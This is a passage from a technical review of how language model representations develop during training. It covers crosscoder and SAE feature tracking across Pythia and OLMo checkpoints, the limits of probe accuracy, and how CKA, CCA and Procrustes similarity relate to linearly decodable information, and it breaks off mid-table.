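Feature directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. The decoder vectors from before and after that point were nearly at right angles. Afterwards they turned more slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. The comparison covers emergent features, whose decoder vectors are so short before step 1,000 that their early directions may be mostly noise. However, each feature began with the same decoder vector at every checkpoint, so the crosscoder's random initialization alone does not explain the change in direction.

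He and colleagues found a change at about the same time using weights instead of activations. They fitted a crosscoder to the readout, the final weights that turn a hidden state into a score for each token. In Pythia, the readout's features changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Over the same steps, linear probes on the readout weights began to distinguish broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. The probes did not use the crosscoder, so their result does not depend on its sparsity penalty. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training recipe, the readout also changed most in the first few percent of training.

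### Simple features before complex ones

Ge and colleagues used fixed rules to pick out three kinds of feature in the larger model. They found 230 previous-token features, each active after one particular token, whatever the current token is. They also found 827 induction features, which are active when a pair of tokens occurs for the second time, but not the first. The remaining 822 were context-sensitive features, each active many times within a few passages on a specific kind of subject.

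The previous-token features arose at about steps 1,000–5,000, and the other two kinds mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the induction circuit, whose second head depends on information from a previous-token head. The dates fit less well, because the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would end before step 2,400 of Pythia, long before most of these induction features appeared. The rule identifies a feature by the tokens on which it is active, not by the heads that produce it, so the circuit could have formed early even though the features appeared late.

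Ge and colleagues also tested whether complex features generally form later. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, rated 100 random emergent features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex). Features rated more complex tended to peak at a later training step ($r = 0.309$, $p = 0.002$), but timing accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

### Testing the decoder norm with probes

All of these results rely on the decoder norm to measure a feature's strength. This measure is less straightforward than it seems because the checkpoints share an encoder. A feature's activation on a token could come almost entirely from the late checkpoints, which would give the early decoder information that the early network may not have had.

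Ge and colleagues checked this with linear probes in a crosscoder with 6,144 features. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict on which tokens the feature was active, using only that checkpoint's activations. The probe's loss was usually low where the decoder norm was high, and the correlation between the two averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153. A high norm is therefore good evidence that the checkpoint's activations contain information about when the feature is active. However, the probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so the test cannot show whether the features correspond to concepts the network uses.

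### From features to behaviour

Ge and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers to find out which features the model uses. In one, the smaller model had to choose the verb after openings such as "The teachers near the desk". The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for "are" over "is" by following the gradient of that preference as the feature's activation moved between its value on the original sentence and its value on a version with the wrong grammatical number.

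The features that contributed most appeared in a plausible order. Features for plural nouns came first, including one specialised in plural subjects. Later features marked phrases that separate a subject from its verb, such as "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different times. A probe for subject number could give a steady score throughout this period, even while the model changed which features it relied on.

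The researchers then removed the features with the highest estimates and measured performance again. Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features disrupted the tasks across checkpoints, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved performance on all but one task. In that task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features harmed performance, but those features alone did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task also needs features that do not distinguish the two names. All the tasks were simple, partly because Pythia models cannot do much harder ones.

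### Statistics before features

The loss falls fast in the first thousand steps, when few new features form. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and only later builds features. The model's predictions quickly came to match both sets of frequencies, as measured in 10 million tokens of text. In this period, the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using those frequencies alone. Hoogland and colleagues' much smaller model also learned token pairs first.

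The second piece of evidence concerns how features share the available dimensions. For feature $i$ at one checkpoint, Ge and colleagues compute

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat d_i\cdot d_j)^2},$$

where $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions score 1/2 each, because they share one dimension. The total over all features first fell and then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70% of the layer's dimensions in the largest crosscoder for the smaller model. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model compresses the features it started with to make room for new ones. The total was lower for the larger model, probably because its crosscoder had fewer features, but it fell and rose in the same way.

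The frequency measurements support the first phase without relying on the crosscoder. The claim that few features form during that phase is less well supported. Ge and colleagues describe the early representations as dense, and a method that explains activations with a few features at a time may miss what develops in a dense representation. Separate SAEs also assume that only a few features are active at a time, so comparing the crosscoder with them does not resolve the question.

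Crosscoders can also fit early checkpoints badly simply because those checkpoints have small activations. The loss adds up squared errors, so these checkpoints have little influence on it unless researchers rescale them. He et al. centre and scale the weights of each checkpoint before fitting their crosscoder.

### Life histories from separate autoencoders

Some researchers still train a separate SAE for each checkpoint, because the same feature can then be active on different tokens at different checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs at seven checkpoints and four layers of Pythia's 160-million and 410-million-parameter models. They measured every feature's activations on the same 20,000 token positions. They then paired features one to one between neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the total correlation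 between their activations, and kept the pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

New features appeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. A small group persisted, with 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger staying matched in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The researchers call these features persistent carriers. By step 1,000, 73% of those in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger already existed. About a third were weakly active even in the randomly initialized network.

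To test whether these carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from all four layers at once. They compared the rise in loss with the effect of removing similar numbers of two other kinds of feature. The first kind held the same place in the hierarchy of activation patterns as the carriers but had a shorter history. The second were narrow features, whose activation patterns did not contain any other feature's pattern.

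| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M model (nats) | Rise in loss, 410M model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (95% interval 0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similar features with shorter histories | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the persistent features clearly mattered more than the others. In the smaller one, the intervals for persistent and shorter-lived features overlap widely, so it is uncertain whether the persistent ones matter more. Removing features one at a time showed no difference between broad and narrow features in either model.

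The carriers' activation patterns settled long before their directions. At step 1,000 their activations already correlated strongly with those at the end of training, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Replacing the carriers' directions in the final SAE with those from step 1,000 raised the smaller model's loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the carriers.

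Stecher and colleagues also used activation patterns at step 1,000 to predict which features would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other feature, the prediction ranked the future carrier higher about four times in five. It was much less effective for finding carriers, because only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest in the smaller model were carriers, though that is nine times the rate expected by chance.

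The study's main weakness is that a feature appears to die if one of the seven SAEs fails to learn it, a problem crosscoders were meant to remove. Each SAE trained on at most 256,000 activations, and SAEs trained with different random seeds differ in most of their features even after 200 million. Repeating the analysis with other seeds changed the number of carriers by no more than 12%, which suggests that the group's size is stable but not that it contains the same features each time.

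Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, make features easier to match across checkpoints by starting each SAE from the parameters of the previous one. Features then tend to keep the same index, and later SAEs need less than a twentieth of the usual training. In Pythia's 410-million-parameter model, features for single tokens were present from the start and features for broader concepts developed later, much as Ge and colleagues found.

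Xu and colleagues tracked how each feature forms using the 25 tokens that activate it most at the end of training. At earlier checkpoints, they measured how much more similar the model's activations were on these tokens than on random tokens. For most features, this difference grew gradually. The method misses features that disappear before the end of training because it starts from the final checkpoint. Feature directions kept drifting even after the features had formed, which agrees with the other two studies.

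This drift is a problem for any study that fits one SAE to the final checkpoint and applies it to earlier ones. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this in *The Birth of Knowledge*, using exam questions and Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 3% of the concepts they tracked were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points in the next 10,000. The network may have learned, lost and relearned these concepts, or it may have encoded them in directions that the SAE does not capture. Sawmya and colleagues mention reorganisation as one possible reason for the dip. A crosscoder could help distinguish these two possibilities because it has separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint.

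### Features that wrongly look new

The most specific criticism of crosscoders comes from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version that Google trained further for conversation. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty had 3,176 features whose decoder norm was close to zero in the base model. This suggested that chat training had created them, but most turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

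Minder and colleagues identify two causes. In "complete shrinkage", a feature is weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its norm there to zero. This happened at step 512 in the French example. In "latent decoupling", the base model also encodes the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there from a different combination of features.

Their test, latent scaling, takes a feature's activations and its decoder vector from the chat model and finds the multiple that best fits the base model's activations:

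$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\lVert \beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}}-a^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

They divide this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. Repeating the test on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals complete shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstructed part reveals latent decoupling.

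They also found that both problems almost disappeared with a BatchTopK crosscoder. Instead of penalising every decoder norm, this crosscoder keeps only the strongest contributions in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. The decoder norm then became a reliable sign of which features were specific to the chat model.

The same mechanism could make features in a training run appear later than they really do. Ge and colleagues' penalty shrinks strong contributions less than L1 does, but it is just as steep near zero, so it would also erase the weak component in the French example. Their probe check suggests that norms usually track the information in the activations. But the correlation over 32 checkpoints could be strong even if the norms were wrong at the one or two checkpoints that determine a feature's onset. Latent scaling could test such cases directly, using the feature's direction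 from a neighbouring checkpoint where it is clearly present, since directions change too much over longer periods.

Ge and colleagues report a related problem. Three features in their largest crosscoder were all active on long passages with repeated text, but each existed for a separate period of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly. The researchers then looked for similar directions in crosscoders of other sizes. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was present at any time, but the total over the whole run grew from three in a crosscoder with 6,144 features to eight in one with 98,304. The network probably refined a single concept, and the shared activations forced the crosscoder to treat each version as a new feature. Ge and colleagues found this only rarely, mostly among features that are active very often. For those features, the number of births and deaths depends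 partly on the size of the dictionary.

Other researchers don't rely on decoder norms alone. *fmxcoders* (2026), which studies crosscoders across layers instead of checkpoints, adds a functional measure to check whether a feature draws on several layers or mainly on one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares a feature's effect on a task at different checkpoints.

### Unnamed features and missing activations

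Researchers usually name a feature from the passages that activate it most, so the name may describe only the strongest cases. Stecher and colleagues tested their names by showing a second language model the top tokens for 20 carriers without the original labels. The two models' labels matched in concept for 18 carriers, but their confidence ratings matched for only 10.

A timeline made only of features with clear names could also leave out the ones that matter most to the model's predictions. Stecher and colleagues divided the smaller model's 51 carriers by how confidently the language model could name them. Removing the 32 named with high or medium confidence raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, although the uncertainty was large (0.06 to 2.55). Many of those 19 responded to stray symbols, such as the character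 that replaces unreadable text, which a researcher would be unlikely to choose as a property to label.

A dictionary also leaves some variance unexplained. The crosscoders trained by He and colleagues explained 81–92% of the variance in the readout weights, and those trained by Ge and colleagues explained roughly 80–90% of the variance in the middle layers' activations. A change confined to the unexplained part would not appear in any feature's curve.

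Sometimes the dictionary fails altogether. In the last layer of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, Stecher and colleagues counted 612 active features at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much SAE training did not bring the features back.

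Measurements that did not use the SAE confirmed that the layer had changed. Its activations fell from about 84 effective dimensions at step 80,000 to 13 at the end of training, and their largest values shrank sevenfold. The drop in the feature count therefore reflected a real change, but not necessarily the loss of hundreds of concepts.

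## Whether probe accuracy can show what a network is learning

Like a sparse dictionary, a probe can miss a change in a network. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2019) trained probes on checkpoints from throughout training and found that the scores hardly changed while the model improved. They concluded that probes are "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics" and proposed a similarity measure instead.

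### Stable scores in an improving model

Their language model was a two-layer LSTM on top of an embedding layer. They trained it for 50 epochs on about 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested it at the end of each epoch. They looked for part of speech, topic (which of 100 Wikipedia articles a word came from) and semantic tags. Semantic tags draw finer distinctions than parts of speech, so a comma that means "and" gets a different tag from a comma that means "or".

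The probe was a small nonlinear classifier. One version predicted the tag of the word the model had just read. Another predicted the tag of the next word, since a language model's activations serve to predict what comes next. Scores stayed fairly stable over training in both versions.

Other measurements showed that the model was changing, as its loss fell and SVCCA showed each layer moving towards its final state. The upper layer settled slightly before the lower one, the reverse of what Raghu and colleagues had found in a deeper LSTM. Saphra and Lopez suggest that their much larger training set explains the difference, but they did not test this. A small gap between two layers is also weak evidence against the view that lower layers settle first.

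Their case against probes is that the representations changed in ways that improved the model's predictions, but the probes did not detect these changes.

### Similarity to a trained tagger

Saphra and Lopez instead trained separate networks called taggers. A tagger is a one-layer LSTM that reads the same kind of text as the language model but predicts the next word's tag rather than the word itself. They ran the language model from each epoch and the finished tagger on the same 191,000 tokens, then compared corresponding layers with SVCCA. They reasoned that if the language model encodes parts of speech, its activations should resemble those of a network trained to predict them.

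They estimated an upper limit for the similarity scores by comparing the language model with a second one that differed only in its random starting parameters. The similarity rose during training but peaked near 0.64, so they did not expect any tagger to score higher. They estimated a lower limit by training taggers on randomly shuffled labels. These taggers could learn nothing about the real tags, yet their similarity to the language model was well above zero, probably because the structure of the input text shapes any network that processes it.

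In the two LSTM layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for coarse parts of speech, less similar to the semantic taggers, and least similar to the topic tagger. Similarity to the topic tagger also took longest to settle. It rose over time but stayed below the similarity to a tagger trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez infer that the model at first discards the wider context that identifies a topic and later learns to keep more of it. They conclude that the model learns parts of speech before topics.

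The embedding layer instead became less similar to the taggers' embedding layers as training went on. Saphra and Lopez suggest that it first learns simple properties of words that help with any language task, then specialises in predicting words. Flat probe scores would not have revealed this.

The SVCCA experiments also took hours, compared with days for the probe experiments, because one tagger can be used for every checkpoint, whereas each checkpoint and layer needs its own probe.

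### Why a probe's score can stay flat

Stable scores show that probes are ineffective only if the model was still learning about these particular properties after the first epoch. It could instead have been improving in other ways. A score can also stay flat because the property is easy to read from almost any representation, because the probe mostly recognises individual words, or because the model learned the property before the first checkpoint.

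If 90 of every 100 words in a test text have only one possible part of speech, a probe that can tell words apart will label those 90 correctly at any checkpoint. What the network learns about context can then affect only the remaining 10 percentage points of accuracy.

Saphra and Lopez suspected something similar, citing work by Zhang and Bowman in which probes with enough training data often did better on random word vectors than on a trained network's activations. Saphra (2021) explains how this can happen in *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*. Random vectors for "philosophy" and "philosophical" lie far apart, so a probe can easily learn a separate tag for each. Training moves the vectors for related words closer together, which makes the words easier to confuse. As a network learns, a probe might therefore gain accuracy from context and lose it from individual words, leaving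 its total accuracy almost unchanged.

Later results show that changes of this kind do not always show up in probe accuracy. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. They also measured selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy when each word form is assigned a random label. Inflection accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints and rose only slightly, while selectivity rose rapidly over the first few checkpoints.

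For lexemes, accuracy tended to fall during training while selectivity slowly rose. Accuracy on the random labels must therefore have fallen even more, which means the probes were becoming worse at identifying words. Lexeme accuracy alone could not separate this from other changes. The rise in selectivity is only weak evidence that the models learned more about lexemes, because lexeme selectivity was still close to zero in the fully trained models.

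The timing of the checkpoints may also have flattened Saphra and Lopez's curves. Their model processed 1,400 tokens per update, so its first checkpoint came after about 162,000 updates. Anything the model learned before then could appear only as a high starting score.

Memorising words helps probes less when they have to predict the next word's tag, but these probes may have had little room to improve. Even the taggers, which were trained for this task, predicted the next word's coarse part of speech correctly only 50% of the time, compared with 93% for the current word.

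A flat probe result can also correctly show that little has changed. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Probes for a text's authorship transferred between the two versions with little loss when they used activations from the text itself. Averaged across models, the loss was at most 0.15 within-class standard deviations at any depth.

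The same study swapped activations between the two versions of a model to locate the source of the difference in their behaviour. In OLMo 2, swapping activations at the text's own positions had no effect at any layer. From layer 14 onwards, the activations at positions after the text carried the difference. The probes correctly showed little change in how the model represented the text, because post-training had mainly changed how the model used that representation to answer.

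### Taggers need labels too

Saphra and Lopez's method removes the need to train a classifier on the language model's activations. The taggers still need labelled training data, but the text used for the comparison can be unlabelled. Zhao and colleagues later used a similar design, with models trained on single product categories in place of taggers, and needed to know each review's category. They note that a low similarity score may mean either that the general model handles a category well without storing anything specific to it, or that it is unable to store that information.

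The results also depend on what the tagger predicts. When Saphra and Lopez used taggers for the current word, the model's similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger was much lower and no longer consistently the highest. The model was most similar to the tagger for finer parts of speech. Their finding that the model learns parts of speech first therefore concerns what it predicts about the next word, and may not apply to what it encodes about words it has already read.

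Saphra's thesis acknowledges that no theory guarantees high similarity between two networks that do the same job, although experiments usually find it. It was also unknown whether language models that are more similar to a tagger predict text better. Saphra calls this an essential test, because one objection to probes was that their scores were not connected to model performance.

### Accuracy near its ceiling

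*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example of a score that stops being informative early in training. The study used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens). Linear probes were trained to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from morally neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". Their mean accuracy across the model's 16 layers rose from 59% at step 0 to 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, but was only 95% at step 36,000.

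Much of this accuracy requires no neural network. A classifier that knows only which words a sentence contains reached 86% on the same task. Reblitz-Richardson compared this word-only baseline with the probe's onset, using a threshold of 70% mean accuracy, for four sets of sentence pairs:

| Difference between the two sentences | Accuracy from words alone | Onset (training step) | Mean probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
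|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

Tasks that are easier to solve from individual words alone have earlier onsets and, in general, higher final scores. The order of onsets may therefore reflect how easy each task is from words alone, rather than the order in which the model learned the properties. The last two onsets are also too close to rank with confidence. For moral meaning in context, the onset varied from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how the researcher split the data, and the grammar probe used only one split.

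Probe accuracy can be more informative when the test pairs share few contrasting words with the training pairs. The pairs for moral meaning in context include "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". Reblitz-Richardson divided such pairs into four types, such as those that change a person's motive and those that change who receives help, then trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with them. Accuracy rose from 55% at the start to 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000, then stayed near that level. A word-only classifier reached about 60%.

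This test rules out memorising particular words, but it does not fully isolate moral meaning. "Humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant, so a probe could partly succeed by detecting negative words that the network represents similarly. A word-only classifier cannot use similarities between different words. Probe accuracy on the new test also plateaued, but later than on the first.

### Measuring how much noise a probe can tolerate

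Accuracy counts how many inputs fall on the correct side of a probe's decision boundary but ignores how far from it they are. To measure this, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations. The critical noise is the smallest tested noise level at which the probe fails, with failure defined as accuracy below 60%:

$$\sigma_\ell^*=\min\{\sigma\in S:\ A(f_\ell,\,h_\ell+\varepsilon)<0.6\},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

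Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations of layer $\ell$, $f_\ell$ is the probe trained on them without noise, $A$ is its accuracy and $S$ is the set of noise levels. The paper calls a representation fragile if its critical noise is low.

For a linear probe, a simplified case shows what this measures. Suppose that every test input lies at distance $m$ from the boundary, on the correct side. Noise at level $\sigma$ leaves an input on that side with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 0.6 when $m/\sigma\approx0.253$, so with a continuous range of noise levels

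$$\sigma^*\approx 3.95\,m.$$

If $m$ doubles between two checkpoints, accuracy without noise is 100% at both, but critical noise doubles. However, multiplying every activation by two also doubles $m$, so critical noise can double even when the relative positions of the inputs have not changed.

This problem explains most of the apparent change late in the OLMo run. Mean critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy barely moved. Reblitz-Richardson then rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint and retrained the probes. After that, critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0.

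Rescaling also removed most of the difference between layers. Before rescaling, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones at step 36,000. After rescaling, the ratio stayed near two throughout training, and even this remaining difference may reflect how activations spread across directions.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling when comparing different layers but considers it unnecessary when comparing one layer across checkpoints. The results give reason for caution about skipping it across checkpoints. The mean covers the same 16 layers at every checkpoint, so a decline that disappears after rescaling suggests that the activations within those layers changed in size during training.

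### Equal accuracy after fine-tuning

A fine-tuning experiment provides the best evidence that critical noise adds information. Reblitz-Richardson started from step 1,000 of OLMo-2 1B and trained three versions of the model for another 1,000 steps, each on different texts, updating only a small set of added weights. Reblitz-Richardson then probed each version on the pairs with one morally loaded word.

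| Text used for fine-tuning | Highest probe accuracy | Mean critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.740 | 7.38 |
| Repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" | 0.750 | 5.63 |
| Writing by Darwin | 0.750 | 6.94 |

Accuracy was almost identical, but the model trained on repeated statements tolerated less noise. The accuracy scores are well below 100%, so a ceiling cannot explain why they match. Representations can therefore differ even when probe accuracy is equal.

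Part of the difference in noise tolerance was again due to scale, since activations in the model trained on repeated statements were about 10% smaller on average. A later addendum to the paper repeats the comparison with a formula in place of the coarse set of noise levels. Rescaling removed about two-thirds of the gap, leaving critical noise at 1.37 for the model trained on repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The remaining difference from the model trained on fables was 0.44, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91, so it was barely distinguishable from zero. The experiment also used only one fine-tuned model per text, so it cannot show how much the result would vary between training runs.

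### Objections to accuracy and objections to probing

The criticism of accuracy is well founded, because a raw accuracy curve can level off early, depend heavily on word identity and hide changes that cancel out. Researchers can address these problems without giving up probes by comparing scores with those of an untrained network and a word-only baseline, testing on unfamiliar words, or using the description length that Voita and Titov proposed. Critical noise may also help, provided the researcher rescales the activations.

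One model with flat curves does not show that probes are ineffective for studying learning in general. Probe scores rose during training in AlphaZero and in several Pythia models. Even the OLMo probe that levelled off at step 4,000 showed a large change before then.

Some objections apply to any probe, however good its score. Saphra's thesis argues that a classifier's success is weak evidence of how a network organises its representations, and that a network may not use information a probe can extract. Description length and critical noise partly answer the first objection, since they measure how easily a probe can learn to distinguish classes and how far apart the network represents them.

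Probe accuracy does not show whether a network can use the information that a probe finds. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* examined the questions that Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model answered incorrectly. During training, the number of these questions for which a probe identified the correct item but the model gave that item a low score grew from 64 to 147. Measuring how similar a network's representations are to a tagger's would not show this either, because similarity also describes activations without testing their effect on the output.

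## What a similarity score says about the information a probe could read

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA and a form of CCA both measure how well linear probes trained on two representations agree, averaged over a very large set of possible targets. Any one target has little effect on this average, so a similarity score may be close to 1 even though a probe for a particular property has gone from chance to perfect accuracy.

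### From a pair of probes to one score

Take two representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same $n$ inputs, with centred columns. A target $z$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per input, that a probe should predict. For grammatical number it might be $+1$ for every plural subject and $-1$ for every singular one. Harvey and colleagues choose the probe's weights $w$ to maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}z^{\top}Xw-\frac{1}{2}w^{\top}G_Xw.$$

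The first term rewards predictions $Xw$ that match the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix $G_X$ determines which weights are expensive. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights, $w^*=\frac{1}{n}G_X^{-1}X^{\top}z$, and therefore the best predictions:

$$Xw^*=K_Xz,\qquad K_X=\frac{1}{n}XG_X^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

The same calculation for $Y$ gives predictions $K_Yz$. The inner product of the two lists of predictions, $z^{\top}K_XK_Yz$, is large when both lists have large magnitudes and follow the same pattern.

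The next step is to average over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that $\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]=I$. The average is $\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)$, and dividing by the corresponding value for each representation with itself gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}.$$

The penalty determines which similarity measure this is:

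- If the penalty is on the size of the weights ($G_X=I$), then $K_X$ is proportional to $XX^{\top}$ and the score is linear CKA.
- If the penalty is on the size of the predictions ($G_X=\frac{1}{n}X^{\top}X$), the score is the mean squared canonical correlation, provided both representations have the same number of dimensions and neither has redundant ones.

SVCCA is a close relative of the second measure, but it averages the correlations without squaring them.

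The penalties differ in how they treat information in low-variance directions. A probe needs large weights to amplify a faint pattern, and CKA's penalty discourages them, so the prediction stays faint. The CCA penalty removes this disadvantage. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes the difference as extra weights in CKA. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the unit patterns across inputs along the principal directions of $X$ and $Y$, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are their variances, then

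$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

A shared direction with 100 times the variance of another in both representations counts 10,000 times as much.

### A new property that barely changes the score

Suppose three properties of the inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, with all eight combinations equally common. The label is $b$. A layer has two units. At an early checkpoint, one unit's activation is $10a$ and the other's is $c$, so their variances are 100 and 1. At a later checkpoint, the first unit's activation is still $10a$, but the second's is now $b$.

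The representations share only $a$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100\times100}{100^2+1^2}\approx0.9999.$$

SVCCA gives a similarity of exactly 1 because the pattern $a$ accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so the 99% cutoff drops everything else. Yet a probe for $b$ goes from chance to perfect accuracy.

CKA can also be near zero when a probe for $b$ is perfect throughout. Suppose the second unit represents $b$ at both checkpoints, while the first switches from $10a$ to $10c$. The representations then share only the low-variance direction that encodes $b$, so CKA is about 0.0001.

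| | The layer gains $b$ and loses $c$ | The layer keeps $b$ and replaces $a$ with $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of a probe for $b$ | 50%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% |

The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5 in both cases because one of the two directions has changed. It detects the new pattern, which CKA and SVCCA nearly or entirely miss. But it doesn't show whether a probe can now read the label, because it would also be 0.5 if the second unit had switched from $c$ to random noise.

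CKA and probe accuracy differ so much because accuracy doesn't depend on the strength of a prediction. With CKA's penalty, the later checkpoint's prediction of $b$ is a hundredth as strong as its prediction of $a$, but it has the right sign for every input. This difference would matter if the activations were noisy. In Reblitz-Richardson's noise test, a probe for $b$ would fail at a tenth of the noise level at which a probe for $a$ would fail.

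### What the Procrustes distance adds

The Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains. If both representations are first scaled to the same total size of 1, the squared distance $P^2$ runs from 0 to 2. For this scaling and CKA's penalty, Harvey and colleagues' bounds become

$$\frac{P^4}{R}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw^*-Yv^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{4P^2-P^4}{R},$$

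where $v^*$ holds the best weights for $Y$. The middle term is the average squared difference between the two probes' predictions. $R$, the participation ratio of $K_X-K_Y$, is roughly the number of directions over which the difference is spread.

A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that probes on the two representations give similar predictions on average. The converse holds only if $R$ is small. When the difference is spread over many directions, the average difference in predictions can be small even though the Procrustes distance is large.

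In the example where the layer gains $b$, $P^2$ is 2/101, or about 0.02, and the average squared difference in predictions is only about 0.0002. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) gives a reason for this gap. CKA sums squared singular values, which gives the largest directions more weight, while a measure closely related to the Procrustes distance sums them unsquared. The Procrustes distance is therefore more sensitive to the new property than CKA, but 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2 is still easy to overlook. The bounds apply to the average over targets and don't guarantee any one probe's accuracy.

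### Deleting information that a probe uses

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared CKA, the Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) on real networks. PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. They argued that a good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't.

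One test deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe after each deletion to classify the sentiment of film reviews. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between models trained from different random seeds.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% before deletion) |
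|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Chance accuracy was 50%, so by the time CKA crossed the threshold, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA crossed it earliest but failed a different test. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish a change of seed from a change of a few layers.

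The threshold in the deletion test is less suitable for studying a single training run. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually much more alike than models with different seeds, so a researcher could treat a smaller fall in CKA as meaningful. The fall would still have to be larger than the random variation from the choice of inputs, and a fall of 0.0001 probably isn't.

Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances between representations went with larger differences in accuracy. In each set, they used the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference. For the other representations, they computed the rank correlation between distance from the reference and difference in accuracy from it.

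| What varied between the representations | Performance measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
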